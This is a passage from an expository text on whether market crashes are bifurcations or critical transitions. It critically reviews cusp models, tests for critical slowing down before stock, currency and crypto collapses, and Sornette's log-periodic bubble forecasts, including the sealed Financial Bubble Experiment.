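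The last two rows of the table show that the cusp clearly outperforms the logistic curve over the whole period with this adjustment, but does worse without it. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can itself create humps. If one sudden move dominates a day, the return and the volatility are nearly the same size, so the adjusted return is close to 1 or −1 however large the move was. Enough such days would produce two humps even in a market with a single attractor.

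The cusp formula also covers systems with one attractor, so it can fit the data better than other models without showing that a market bifurcates. In the version that Barunik and Kukacka prefer for 1984–2010, b is about −1.3 unless trading volume changes enormously, and a negative b means one attractor. Their restricted model, with two coefficients fixed at zero, also has a higher likelihood than the unrestricted one. This would be impossible if the computer had found the best fit for both, so some of the coefficients are probably not the best ones.

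They also fitted the model to successive half-year windows. The cusp fitted better than the logistic curve until about 2003, then no better, and sometimes worse, until about 2009. The put/call ratio had a clear effect only until 1996, and in most windows a statistical test could not rule out a distribution with a single hump. A warning based on the cusp's better fit would have been active during years of steady growth in the 1980s and 1990s and inactive in the years before 2008.

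*Dynamic bifurcations on financial markets* (Kozłowska, Denys and colleagues, 2016) recounts an earlier case in which two humps in market data misled researchers. One group studying 116 American shares saw the distribution of the balance between buying and selling change from one hump to two, and interpreted this as a change of phase. Marc Potters and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud answered that the general statistical properties of trading volume produce the same pattern without a change of phase. Kozłowska and colleagues still argue from other indicators that bifurcations occurred in Polish, German and American share indices during the bubble before 2008.

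### House prices and two kinds of expectation

Zeeman assumed a cusp. Later economists have tried to derive one from what buyers expect and how they learn. Bolt, Demertzis and colleagues (2011), in *Complex Methods in Economics*, do this for house prices. Let X be the gap between the price of houses and their fundamental value, which the model calculates from rents, as a fraction of that value. All buyers agree on the fundamental value but not on what will happen to the gap. One group expects it to shrink and the other expects it to widen, so that

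Xₜ = [θ + (n₁φ₁ + n₂φ₂)Xₜ₋₁]/1.05

Here φ₁ is below 1, φ₂ is above 1, n₁ and n₂ are the shares of the two groups, θ is a bias common to both groups, and 1.05 is a discount factor. After each period, people tend to switch to whichever expectation has earned more.

If X is near zero and there is no bias, both groups earn about the same and each has half the buyers. A small gap between the price and its fundamental value then changes by a factor of (φ₁ + φ₂)/2.1 per period. With φ₁ = 0.94 and φ₂ = 1.14, the factor is 0.990, so prices return to their fundamental value. With φ₁ = 0.96 and φ₂ = 1.16, the factor is 1.0095, so prices drift away.

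They do not drift away for ever, because betting on a growing gap loses money once the gap stops growing, and buyers then change sides. With the switching speed that Bolt and colleagues use, the resting points in the second case satisfy, to a good approximation,

θ + 0.01X − 0.25X³ = 0

This is the cusp again, where the bias θ corresponds to a and the average strength of trend-following to b. Without bias, house prices can settle 20 per cent above or below their fundamental value. In Bolt and colleagues' diagram, a bias of about 0.0005 is enough to switch them from one level to the other.

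The switch is abrupt as a function of θ but very slow in time. At θ = 0.001, X grows by less than 0.002 per period, so going from 0 to 0.2 takes over a hundred periods. A bifurcation diagram has no time axis, so a vertical line in it need not mean a crash.

Bolt and colleagues estimated the model from quarterly data for the United States and the Netherlands from 1970 to 2010, and reported values of φ₁ and φ₂ similar to those in the example. The similarity is not decisive, because a difference of 0.02 in each parameter separates a market with one attractor from a market with two. Surveys of people's house price expectations cannot detect a bias of a twentieth of a percentage point.

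### A bubble on a centre manifold

Smug's doctoral thesis, *Critical Transitions in Financial Models* (2018), applies the reduction theorem to a model of stock and bond prices that Vyacheslav Yukalov, Sornette and Elizaveta Yukalova published in 2009. The model's control parameter is the sensitivity of the price to past prices. For some values, the stock price repeatedly rises into a bubble and collapses. Smug uses a centre manifold to predict when a bubble will end.

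The normal form of the fold shows why this can work. Just past the bifurcation, dx/dt = m + x² has the solution

x = √m tan(√m (t − t₀))

where t₀ is the time at which x passes zero. It starts slowly, accelerates and becomes infinite a time π/(2√m) after t₀. With m = 0.01, 15.7 units of time remain when x is 0, 7.9 when it is 0.1 and 2.0 when it is 0.5. In the full model the price never becomes infinite, because terms that the normal form leaves out take over and the bubble bursts. Smug therefore calls the infinite point the *ghost* of a singularity. Fitting a tangent curve to the early part of a bubble gives an estimate of when the ghost, and with it the crash, will arrive.

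This use of the theorem is attractive because fitting the curve does not require knowing every coefficient of the model. Smug tested it on simulated bubbles and compared it with a Monte Carlo method, which relies on many random simulations. The simulated bubbles were certain to come from a fold, but bubbles in real markets may not, and nobody can observe the sensitivity to past prices directly. Smug also points out that the true mechanisms in finance keep changing because they depend on human decisions and regulation.

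### An economy that hires more slowly than it fires

Stanislao Gualdi, Marco Tarzia, Francesco Zamponi and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2015) found a sharp boundary between low unemployment and a collapse in employment in an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which many separate firms follow simple rules. Firms hire when demand exceeds their output and lay workers off when it falls short. The boundary lies at a critical value of the control parameter, the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed. Near this value, small fluctuations can make the simulated economy jump between the two states.

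A much cruder calculation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose demand is alternately 10 per cent above and 10 per cent below current output. If firms close a tenth of the gap when they expand and a fifth when they contract, output rises by 1 per cent and then falls by 2 per cent. Workers who lose their jobs also stop buying, so demand falls along with output and nothing halts the decline. After 100 rounds, output is down to 36 per cent of its starting level. If the two speeds are exchanged, output grows by about 1 per cent a round until everyone has a job.

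In this toy version, full employment ends without a fold. Output grows until it reaches a ceiling set by the number of available workers, and stays there as long as the growth rate is positive. The ceiling makes the rule non-smooth, so theorems about smooth systems do not apply there. Gualdi and colleagues' model is far richer, and they found the boundary by simulating many parameter combinations instead of deriving it from a normal form. They showed that the boundary persists under many changes to the model. If firms go bankrupt when their debt exceeds a limit, the model also has a region of recurrent crises, in which unemployment rises sharply and then falls again.

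When employment is steady, the counts of hires and departures that many countries collect cannot be used to estimate the control parameter, because the two counts are equal whatever the ratio of the speeds. Estimating the ratio would require data on how strongly individual firms react to a shortfall in demand compared with an excess of the same size. Ordinary sales records do not measure the excess, because they include only the orders that a firm could fill.

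## Critical slowing down before market crashes

If a crash is a critical transition, the market should recover more and more slowly from small shocks beforehand. Anyone with a record of prices can look for this slowing without making the assumptions about how people trade that are needed to fit a cusp or simulate an economy.

Most researchers subtract a smooth trend from the prices and compute the usual indicators, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation, in a sliding window over the residuals. They measure any rise in an indicator with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the indicator rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step.

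### What detrending does to prices

Daily returns, the percentage changes in price, are of little use here because their autocorrelation is close to zero. Price levels are also a problem because they behave much like a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last. A random walk has no equilibrium to return to, but subtracting a trend makes it appear to have one.

The table gives the lag-1 autocorrelation of daily readings for several recovery times, before and after subtracting a moving average. The weights of the average follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 trading days, a common choice in these studies.

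| Recovery time | Before detrending | After detrending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 5 days | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 10 days | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 days | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| None (random walk) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the price never recovers. The gap between the price and its moving average closes because the average follows the price, so an autocorrelation of 0.80 in detrended prices is not evidence of an equilibrium.

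Detrending also hides much of the slowing down. If the recovery time grows from 10 days to 100, the autocorrelation rises by only 0.04, which is less than the standard error of about 0.06 for an estimate from 100 days of data. A longer averaging window hides less. With a window of 20 days instead of 10, a detrended random walk has an autocorrelation of 0.90.

### Stock indices before four crashes

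Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, studied the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They used the Dow Jones for all four crashes, the S&P 500 and NASDAQ for the last three, and the German DAX and British FTSE for 2000 and 2008. For each crash they took 1,000 days of closing prices, ending at the index's highest point in the crash year. They computed the indicators in 500-day windows and measured the trend over the last 250 days.

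Autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all before every crash, but variance rose, most clearly in the Dow. Guttal and colleagues tested more than 1.25 million combinations of windows and smoothing, including averages much longer than 10 days, and found the same pattern. They infer that the random shocks grew stronger while the recovery rate stayed the same, which would raise the variance but not the autocorrelation. If they are right, the market crashed far from any bifurcation.

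The variance result is less secure than the autocorrelation result. Guttal and colleagues compared the trends with those in three kinds of artificial series, all with constant volatility. Real volatility changes over time, so a year of rising variance is more likely to occur by chance in real markets than in those series.

The Dow's own history is a better comparison. In 115 years of data, Guttal and colleagues found sixteen episodes in which τ exceeded 0.9 for both variance and slow fluctuations. Five preceded the four great crashes, four preceded lesser crises and seven were false alarms. Even this count is generous, because one of the lesser crises occurred in Israel, in October 1983, and one of the five warnings before great crashes began in December 1995. An investor who sold American shares then would have missed more than four years in which the Dow doubled. In September 2015 Guttal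 and colleagues saw strong rises in variance in the NASDAQ and the DAX and wrote that a crisis could follow if the rises continued. Neither index crashed on the scale of 2008 in the following year.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, used shorter records of 200 and 500 days, with windows half as long. They added the 1997 Asian crisis and two other series for 2008: the TED spread, a measure of perceived credit risk, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. A naive test, which ignores the overlap between windows, showed a highly significant trend in autocorrelation in all twelve cases, but the trend was downward in nine. To account for the overlap, they also reshuffled each series' daily returns 1,000 times and counted how often the resulting artificial prices had a rising trend at least as strong as the real one.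 The table gives these proportions.

| Crisis and series | Autocorrelation, 200 days | Autocorrelation, 500 days | Standard deviation, 200 days | Standard deviation, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, S&P 500 | 0.045 | 0.838 | 0.309 | 0.439 |
| 1997, Hang Seng | 0.668 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 0.222 |
| 2000, NASDAQ | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.062 | 0.683 |
| 2008, S&P 500 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
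| 2008, TED spread | 0.193 | 0.702 | 0.974 | 0.331 |
| 2008, VIX | 0.872 | 0.825 | 0.971 | 0.710 |

Only the autocorrelation trend before October 1987 has a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. Diks and colleagues call this evidence of slowing down, and the upward trend persisted over a broad range of smoothing and window lengths. But twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance 46 per cent of the time, and with 500 days of data the trend was downward.

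The end dates of the data may also matter. Guttal and colleagues found no slowing down before the same crash, but their data end at the peak in late August 1987. Diks and colleagues used data up to 13 October, so their last 100-day window includes about seven weeks in which prices were already falling. A warning that depends on those weeks would still be useful, but it would come after the peak.

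Diks and colleagues also tried mutual information, which can capture nonlinear as well as linear dependence. It seemed to give a strong signal in the TED spread before 2008, with a proportion of 0.018, but they found that a few unusually large movements early in the record had distorted the estimate. After they corrected it, the trend was slightly downward and the proportion was 0.576.

Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016), in *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, studied stock markets in the United States and ten European countries from October 2002 to July 2007. Autocorrelation rose before the financial crisis only in Portugal, and it seemed to fall in France and the United States. In several countries it had risen in late 2005, before a brief fall in share prices in May 2006 that Gatfaoui and colleagues do not regard as a change of regime. The variance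 of the logarithms of the indices gave no warning. When they used cumulative returns instead, variance rose in eight of the eleven countries, and skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, also gave a signal in eight. They judged these trends mainly from charts.

### Rising variance and ordinary volatility

For a series with a stable variance, the variance of the residuals is tied exactly to the size of their daily changes:

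variance of the residuals = variance of their daily changes / (2(1 − ρ))

If the lag-1 autocorrelation ρ stays the same, the variance can rise only if the daily changes become larger. In a series of log prices, those changes are almost the same as daily returns, and financial analysts call their variability volatility. So a rising variance with a flat autocorrelation shows only that volatility is rising.

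Guttal and colleagues nevertheless found that the variance of the residuals rose consistently in the NASDAQ before the 1987 crash, and in the Dow and the S&P 500 before the 2000 crash, but volatility did not. The likely reason is that the two measures use different units. Volatility is calculated from returns, which are percentages, but they probably measured the residuals in index points, since their description of them mentions no logarithms. If an index rises by 40 per cent and its percentage fluctuations stay the same, its variance in points nearly doubles. The Dow rose by about that much in the year before its peak in August 1987.

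The results of Gatfaoui and colleagues fit this explanation, because cumulative returns also grow with the index, and several European indices more than doubled between 2002 and 2007. Diks and colleagues used logarithms throughout and found no significant rise in the standard deviation. The explanation would also reconcile the rising variance with Sornette's remark that volatility was often stable or falling before the great crashes. It doesn't explain the rise in variance before the 2008 crash, though, because the Dow was no higher at its peak in spring 2008 than a year earlier.

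If variance rises only because the price level has risen, it shows only that prices have gone up a lot. This may be a reason to worry about a bubble, but an investor can see it directly in the index.

Bertschinger and Pfante (2020), in *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils*, compared a slowing-down indicator with plain volatility. They took three agent-based models, each with a different cause of turmoil, and built an indicator for each:

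- In the first model, traders have already exploited every familiar pattern of price movements, and an unfamiliar one throws the market off balance. The indicator is the rarity of the latest pattern of rises and falls.
- In the second, the market loses stability when too many traders follow trends. The indicator measures how much better the recent variance fits the growth expected near a bifurcation than a constant level.
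- In the third, banks borrow more when markets are calm, until prices collapse. The indicator is recent volatility.

The pattern and volatility indicators were almost perfect on simulations of their own models, at least one day ahead. The slowing-down indicator was less accurate on simulations of its own model, the one with a real loss of stability, where it did about as well as the other two and slightly better at longer horizons.

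Bertschinger and Pfante then applied all three to the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2016. The scores use the same scale as in the earlier comparison of neural networks, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Days ahead | Pattern | Slowing down | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 28 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Only the slowing-down and volatility indicators did somewhat better than chance could plausibly explain, and only one day ahead. On the shares of 401 companies, volatility again did slightly better than the slowing-down indicator, and the pattern indicator did about as well as guessing. Turmoil followed high volatility rather than the low volatility that precedes it in the model of bank lending, so the data do not support that model's mechanism.

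These scores are evidence against using the slowing-down indicator for forecasts, since a simpler measure does as well or better. They are weaker evidence about bifurcations, because Bertschinger and Pfante's indicator uses only the variance. It was also meant to predict turbulent periods rather than crashes, and high volatility tends to persist whatever its cause.

### Currencies and cryptocurrencies

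A warning that lasts only a few days would leave hardly any trace in daily prices. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, therefore used individual transactions in the Australian dollar against the yen from 1995 to 2010 and the Swiss franc against the yen in 2008 and 2009. They sampled the exchange rates every 15 or 30 seconds and counted a warning only when autocorrelation, variance and the strength of slow fluctuations rose together to unusually high levels. Such signals appeared for up to three days before the Australian dollar's steepest fall, which took 10 to 15 minutes on 6 October 2008.

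Wen and colleagues then sampled the data at longer intervals. In the Australian dollar data from 2005 on, most of the signals survived at intervals of up to two minutes, and most disappeared beyond ten minutes. In the earlier data, about half were unreliable at any longer interval. They conclude that studies with coarser data can miss a real signal. That is plausible, but they used a 600-hour stretch at every interval so that the six-hour readings would fit. A three-day signal makes up only a small part of such a stretch, which would weaken it at any sampling rate.

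Wen and colleagues also counted how often a signal came before a large movement, defined as one of the largest 5 per cent. Such movements were 1.73 to 11.93 times as likely after a signal as without one. The ratio was lowest for autocorrelation in the franc and highest for variance in the Australian dollar. Volatility clusters, so large movements tend to follow periods of high variance even without a threshold. The researchers also chose their settings to perform well on the same data. The autocorrelation result is more interesting because clustering does not explain it so easily, but they did not check whether autocorrelation improves on a forecast from volatility alone.

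Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis (2020), in *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, examined daily prices of six cryptocurrencies from January 2016 to March 2018. The standard deviation rose while autocorrelation stayed near 0.8, a level that a detrended random walk can also produce. Like Guttal and colleagues, they conclude that growing noise caused the collapses. They also list a sudden increase in the standard deviation as a warning for each currency, but Litecoin and NEM had begun to fall two days before their warnings.

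*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) is the most detailed recent test and covers seven collapses in the bitcoin futures market between 2022 and 2025. Traders in this market bet with borrowed money. If the price moves against them, the exchange automatically closes their positions, and the forced sales push the price further. On 10 October 2025, this feedback wiped out more than $19 billion of positions within hours.

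Garcia Seuma looked for rising autocorrelation in the price and in up to four measures of borrowing and trading, using 39 combinations of settings for each. For three of these variables, the table gives the share of combinations that showed a significant rise.

| Collapse | Price | Open positions | Balance of buying and selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 0.67 | 0.38 | no data |
| November 2022 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
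| August 2024 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| December 2024 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| February 2025 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| April 2025 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| October 2025 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The price signal is missing in February and October 2025, when unexpected news about tariffs set off the collapses. Garcia Seuma suggests that the other five collapses built up over hours or days, which left time for a signal to develop, but stresses that this is a hypothesis drawn from the same seven cases. The other collapses do not support what October 2025 alone would have suggested, that the signal is in borrowing and trading rather than in the price.

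The price result looks better than those for stock indices, but it may still be due to chance. The significance test is the naive one, and the 39 combinations all use the same data. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least five of seven collapses would show a rise 23 per cent of the time. Garcia Seuma ran a stricter check on another result, which was that the variance of the balance between buying and selling fell before all six collapses with data. A comparison with 300 ordinary moments suggested that this was unlikely to be chance. But the textbook sign is a rise in variance, and two of the six falls in variance were within the ordinary range.

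### Slower recovery from recessions

In *Using critical slowing down indicators to understand economic growth rate variability*, Rye and Jackson (2020) applied the same indicators to gross domestic product per person, with records going back to 1820 for nine countries. They removed a trend with a timescale of about 30 years and typically computed autocorrelation in 15-year windows. In about 70 per cent of rich countries, autocorrelation rose from 1900 to the 1940s, fell until about 1970 and then rose again. The pattern was statistically significant in about half of them. Only about 5 per cent of poor countries had the pattern.

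Rye and Jackson interpret the recent rise as a sign that economies now take longer to return to their growth path. They found no clear tipping point after any period of slowing down, so the indicator did not work as a warning of critical transitions here. It may still measure something real about recessions. But with 15 yearly readings the standard error of an autocorrelation is about 0.2, and the rich countries went through the same wars and depression, so they are not independent cases. In a larger set of some 130 countries since 1960, autocorrelation rose significantly in 40 per cent and fell significantly in 20 per cent, which means either that economies have moved in opposite directions or that the test detects trends too easily.

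In 2020 they thought recovery from the pandemic could be slow. The United States was among the countries with rising autocorrelation, but its output was back above its pre-pandemic level by mid-2021. Enormous government support helped, so this quick recovery is only weak evidence against their view.

### Why the signal might be missing

Autocorrelation in daily share prices did not rise reliably before crashes. One explanation is that crashes are not bifurcations. Another is that traders remove the signal from prices. Suppose everyone knew that a share was 5 per cent below its equilibrium and would recover a tenth of the gap each day. Buying it would bring an expected gain of half a per cent by tomorrow, so traders would buy until the gap closed. The slow recovery would then have to appear somewhere else, for example in borrowing. A third explanation is that the signal exists in prices but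 is too brief for daily data. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Autocorrelation in daily prices | In prices by the minute or faster | In other variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes are not bifurcations | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Traders remove the signal from prices | Flat | Flat | Rises |
| The signal is too brief | Flat | Rises | May rise in fast data |

Daily share prices therefore cannot separate them, no matter how many indices one adds. Higher-frequency data could, but the evidence conflicts. Wen and colleagues found signals in currency data sampled at intervals of up to two minutes. Guttal and colleagues report that one-minute data for the American indices gave much the same results as daily data, with no critical slowing down. A stock market crash may develop differently from a 15-minute fall in a currency.

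The evidence from other variables is also mixed. Diks and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tan and Cheong that found slowing down in the American housing market. Houses are slow and expensive to trade, so a predictable pattern could survive there, as the second explanation requires. Guttal and colleagues doubt whether the result holds under different settings. In Garcia Seuma's data, the variable with the strongest signal changes from one collapse to the next. If traders were hiding a bifurcation that always works through borrowing, the strongest signal should appear in the same variable each time.

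Kang (2026), in *The Physics of Price Discovery*, measured instability in the Korean stock market more directly, by estimating how many further surges each surge of trading by private investors sets off, on average. If the average were one, surges would keep themselves going. The estimate is 0.998, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.66, which does not contain the estimate. It is therefore impossible to say how close the market was to instability.

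Choosing which variable to test is hard even when the equations are known. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* analyses a system with momentum and friction in which the autocorrelation of the position approaches 1 near the threshold, but the autocorrelation of the velocity does not. A return is the rate of change of a price, so it corresponds to velocity, and an analyst who studied only returns could miss the slowing down. In Zeeman's model of the stock exchange, by contrast, the rate of change is the state variable, and tests on price levels provide little information about it.

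Growing noise fits the stock market results best, at least for 2008, when percentage fluctuations grew before the crash but autocorrelation stayed flat. But a market whose traders had erased the slow recovery could show the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need minute-by-minute records of borrowing and trading positions before many crashes in the same market, and would have to choose the variable and analysis settings before looking at the results.

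## Forecasting the end of bubbles from accelerating prices

The tests in the previous section looked for slower recovery from small shocks, but Sornette's own forecasts rely mostly on prices that rise faster and faster. Since the 1990s, he and his collaborators have fitted one formula to share indices, house prices, oil and other assets, and have published dates by which bubbles would probably end. Their work is the most sustained attempt to turn the claim about crises into testable forecasts.

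### Dragon-kings and black swans

The sizes of earthquakes, forest fires and daily share price movements roughly follow a *power law*, meaning that each time the size doubles, the number of events falls by the same factor. The physicist Per Bak concluded that a great earthquake starts as a small one and does not stop, so nothing beforehand could distinguish the two. Nassim Taleb's *black swans* are rare events of great impact that also come as surprises.

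Sornette uses the term "dragon-kings" for events that are too large for the curve that fits the other events and that are produced by an extra mechanism. The examples in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* include Paris, which is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, and the final rupture of a loaded material, which releases many times more energy than any earlier crack.

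In markets, dragon-kings appear in the *drawdowns* of the Dow Jones, its falls from a peak to the next trough, but not in its daily returns. Sornette points out that the Nasdaq falls by 10 per cent in a day about once in four years, or on one trading day in a thousand. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would occur once in four million years, yet many markets have had crashes of that size within a few decades. Anders Johansen and Sornette found that a single curve describes about 99 per cent of drawdowns. They rejected, at the 99.9 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that the rest also follow it. Two thirds of these outliers were crashes that followed large bubbles.

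This is good evidence that large losses on successive days are not independent. It is weaker evidence of a special mechanism, because volatility clusters even without a bubble, and clustering makes long runs of losses more common. A forecaster also needs to know what share of bubbles end in a dragon-king. The result can also depend on how researchers divide the data. Some seismologists have found an excess of very large earthquakes along single faults, but others reply that the excess disappears in data for the whole region.

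Sornette and Ouillon (*Dragon-kings*, 2012) call the black swan view dangerous because nobody can be responsible for a pure surprise. This is a good reason to look for precursors, but it doesn't show that they exist. Sornette and Ouillon acknowledge that the field is "very delicate and difficult", partly because data on extreme events are scarce.

### Growth that reaches infinity in finite time

A price that grows at a constant rate doubles at equal intervals. If the growth rate rises with the price, each doubling takes less time than the last. The simplest case is

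dp/dt = p²

Suppose a price follows p = 1/(1 − t), so that its percentage growth rate rises with the price itself. The price starts at 1 when t = 0, reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875, and becomes infinite at t = 1, a *finite-time singularity*. In a market, this feedback could come from buyers who imitate one another, or from trading rules that trigger purchases after a rise. No real price becomes infinite, so the growth has to change before t = 1.

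The model that Sornette developed with Johansen and Olivier Ledoit keeps the price finite and lets only its growth rate become infinite. Let g be the growth rate, and suppose that

dg/dt = g³

with g = 1 at t = 0. Then g = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. Adding up the growth gives ln p = A − √(1 − 2t), so the price at t = 0.5 is only 2.7 times its starting value. More generally,

ln p = A + B(T − t)^m

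where T is the *critical time*, B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to a volcano that swells before it erupts, explains that m must lie in this range for the measured quantity to stay finite while its rate of change does not.

The link to crashes comes from an economic argument. Suppose a crash would cut the price by a fraction κ, and let h be the *hazard*, the probability per unit of time that the crash happens. Investors will hold the asset only if its price grows at the rate κh in the meantime, to compensate for the risk. The price therefore accelerates as a crash becomes more likely.

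On this account, T is the time at which the hazard is greatest, but the crash may come earlier or not at all. For example, if the price rises by 65 per cent on the way to T and a crash would take off 30 per cent, the chance of reaching T without one is e^(−0.5/0.3), or about 19 per cent, where 0.5 is the logarithm of 1.65. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of ways to test for a bubble in AI shares, also stresses that the theory concerns the hazard and does not fix the timing.

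### The full formula

The complete model adds oscillations to the accelerating trend:

ln p(t) = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | The critical time |
| A | The logarithm of the price at T |
| B | The size of the accelerating trend, negative for a rising price |
| m | The shape of the acceleration; at m = 1 the trend is ordinary exponential growth |
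| C | The size of the oscillations |
| ω | Their frequency, measured against ln(T − t) instead of time |
| φ | Their phase |

This is the *log-periodic power law* model (often LPPL or LPPLS). The cosine repeats each time the time remaining shrinks by the factor e^(2π/ω). For ω = 9.06 that factor is 2, so successive peaks of the oscillation might come 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before T. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) interprets the oscillations as phases of optimism and scepticism that alternate faster as the bubble becomes less stable.

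### Fitting the critical time

Sornette's group scans thousands of price series every week. In its 2010 procedure, it cut each series into overlapping stretches of between 91 and 1,092 days, fitted the formula to every stretch and discarded fits whose parameters fell outside a permitted range. It then fitted artificial series with similar fluctuations. From the resulting values for T, the group published the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which it interprets as having a 60 per cent probability of containing T, and a wider range for 90 per cent. Because the stretches share most of their data, these percentages measure how much the fits disagree and are not well-tested probabilities.

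The critical time is hard to estimate even with very little noise. For example, a price that starts at 100 and follows the trend part of the formula with m = 0.5 and T at day 1,000 rises to 198 by day 900. A second curve with m = 0.37 and T at day 1,100 can stay within half a per cent of the first for all 900 days, and many shares move more than that on an ordinary day. At day 900, the bubble has 100 days left on the first curve and 200 on the second. Genuine oscillations would help to distinguish the curves, but fitting them requires three more parameters.

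Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette made the calculation more stable in 2013. They replaced the cosine and its phase with a cosine and a sine that have separate coefficients. Ordinary regression then finds four of the parameters, and the computer searches for only T, m and ω. The search is less likely to stop at a poor solution, but the data contain no more information about T than before.

### Bifurcation or phase transition?

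*Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) traces the model to the economics of rational bubbles, research on herding, and the physics of bifurcations and phase transitions. The model draws mainly on phase transitions. In a magnet, atoms tend to align with their neighbours, and near a critical temperature a small disturbance can affect the whole piece. As the temperature nears this value, the response grows as a power of the remaining distance. Sornette replaces the atoms with traders who imitate one another. If imitation strengthens steadily towards a critical value, the hazard of a crash should grow as a power of the time remaining.

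The connection with bifurcation theory is looser. The equation dp/dt = p² is the normal form of the fold at its critical parameter value, and Smug's simulated bubbles accelerate after a fold. But near a fold the runaway has a fixed exponent, whereas forecasters estimate m from the data. The log-periodic oscillations come from a further hypothesis rather than from the reduction theorem. This hypothesis, *discrete scale invariance*, holds that a pattern looks the same only when magnified by particular factors, such as 2. The theorem therefore does not justify the formula, and the forecasts test a theory of how traders imitate each other rather than the theorem.

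### Forecasts up to 2009

Sornette's 2009 paper lists several forecasts that the group had issued in advance.

| Forecast | Issued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Nikkei index will rise by 50 per cent by the end of 1999 | January 1999 | Sornette reports a rise of more than 49 per cent |
| A bubble in Chinese shares traded in Hong Kong will end in early 2008 | October 2007 | A 20 per cent fall about a month later, then a much deeper one |
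| The oil price is in a bubble close to its end | June 2008 | The price peaked on 3 July 2008 |
| A bubble in credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, will end between March and May 2009 | February 2009 | Sornette counts it as a success |
| The Shanghai Composite will most likely crash between 17 and 27 July 2009 | 10 July 2009 | Still open when Sornette wrote |

The Shanghai index reached its highest close on 4 August, eight days after the forecast window ended, and had lost more than a fifth by the end of the month. This was a respectable near miss, since a 60 per cent window should miss two times in five. The Nikkei forecast was right that the index would rise, when most forecasters expected a fall. But the index rose by about 37 per cent between the last trading days of 1998 and 1999, so the figure of 49 per cent depends on a favourable starting date. The fall in Hong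 Kong began before the date Sornette had given.

In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette also claims advance warnings of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. His group had posted the housing warning in June 2005. *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, by Sornette, Demos and colleagues, describes one of the Chinese cases, in which the group's automated system diagnosed the bubble before the crash.

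These are real forecasts, and some were impressive, but the forecaster chose which ones to list. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many warnings failed.

### Sealed forecasts

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) designed *The Financial Bubble Experiment* to avoid this problem. They wrote down their forecasts and kept them secret for six months, publishing only a digital fingerprint of each document, which is a string of characters calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. The group therefore could not revise a forecast or quietly drop one, and traders could not react to the forecasts during those six months.

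The first round had four assets. The last two columns give the group's own verdict and the largest fall between the forecast and late April 2010.

| Asset | 60 per cent window | Verdict | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October – 29 November 2009 | Bubble ended in the window | 11% in 30 days |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 – 16 January 2010 | Bubble had already ended | 0.7% in 13 days |
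| Gold | 5 November 2009 – 25 February 2010 | Bubble ended in the window | 13% in 68 days |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 – 16 March 2010 | Unclear | 12% in 32 days |

Both hits are debatable. Brazilian shares stopped rising during the window, but their 11 per cent fall came about two weeks after even the wider window had closed. Gold peaked in early December, but it had reached a new record by mid-May 2010 and continued to rise until September 2011. In its second round, the group again listed gold as a bubble, this time priced in Swiss francs.

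The bond forecast shows that even a weak signal could lead to a forecast. Only 11 of the 619 stretches of data had produced an acceptable fit. Sornette and colleagues say that their "bubble index" would have excluded this forecast. The index may be a real improvement, but they developed it after seeing the result.

The main difficulty is defining the benchmark. The experiment was supposed to show that the group could forecast the end of bubbles better than chance, but the first document says that chance "remains to be quantified" and leaves the definition of a success for later. Falls of 11 to 13 per cent are not unusual, since the largest fall in six months averages about 16 per cent for a price that moves at random, with no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent a year. The group acknowledged that it was looking at moderate corrections, because great crashes are so rare that a test on them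 would take longer than an academic career.

In May 2010, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues sealed a second round of forecasts in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), covering seven assets and giving four dated windows for the end of a bubble. The NASDAQ window ran from 5 July to 12 August. The index had its lowest close of the year on 2 July, three days before the window opened, and was above its spring peak by early November, so it is hard to see this as the end of a bubble.

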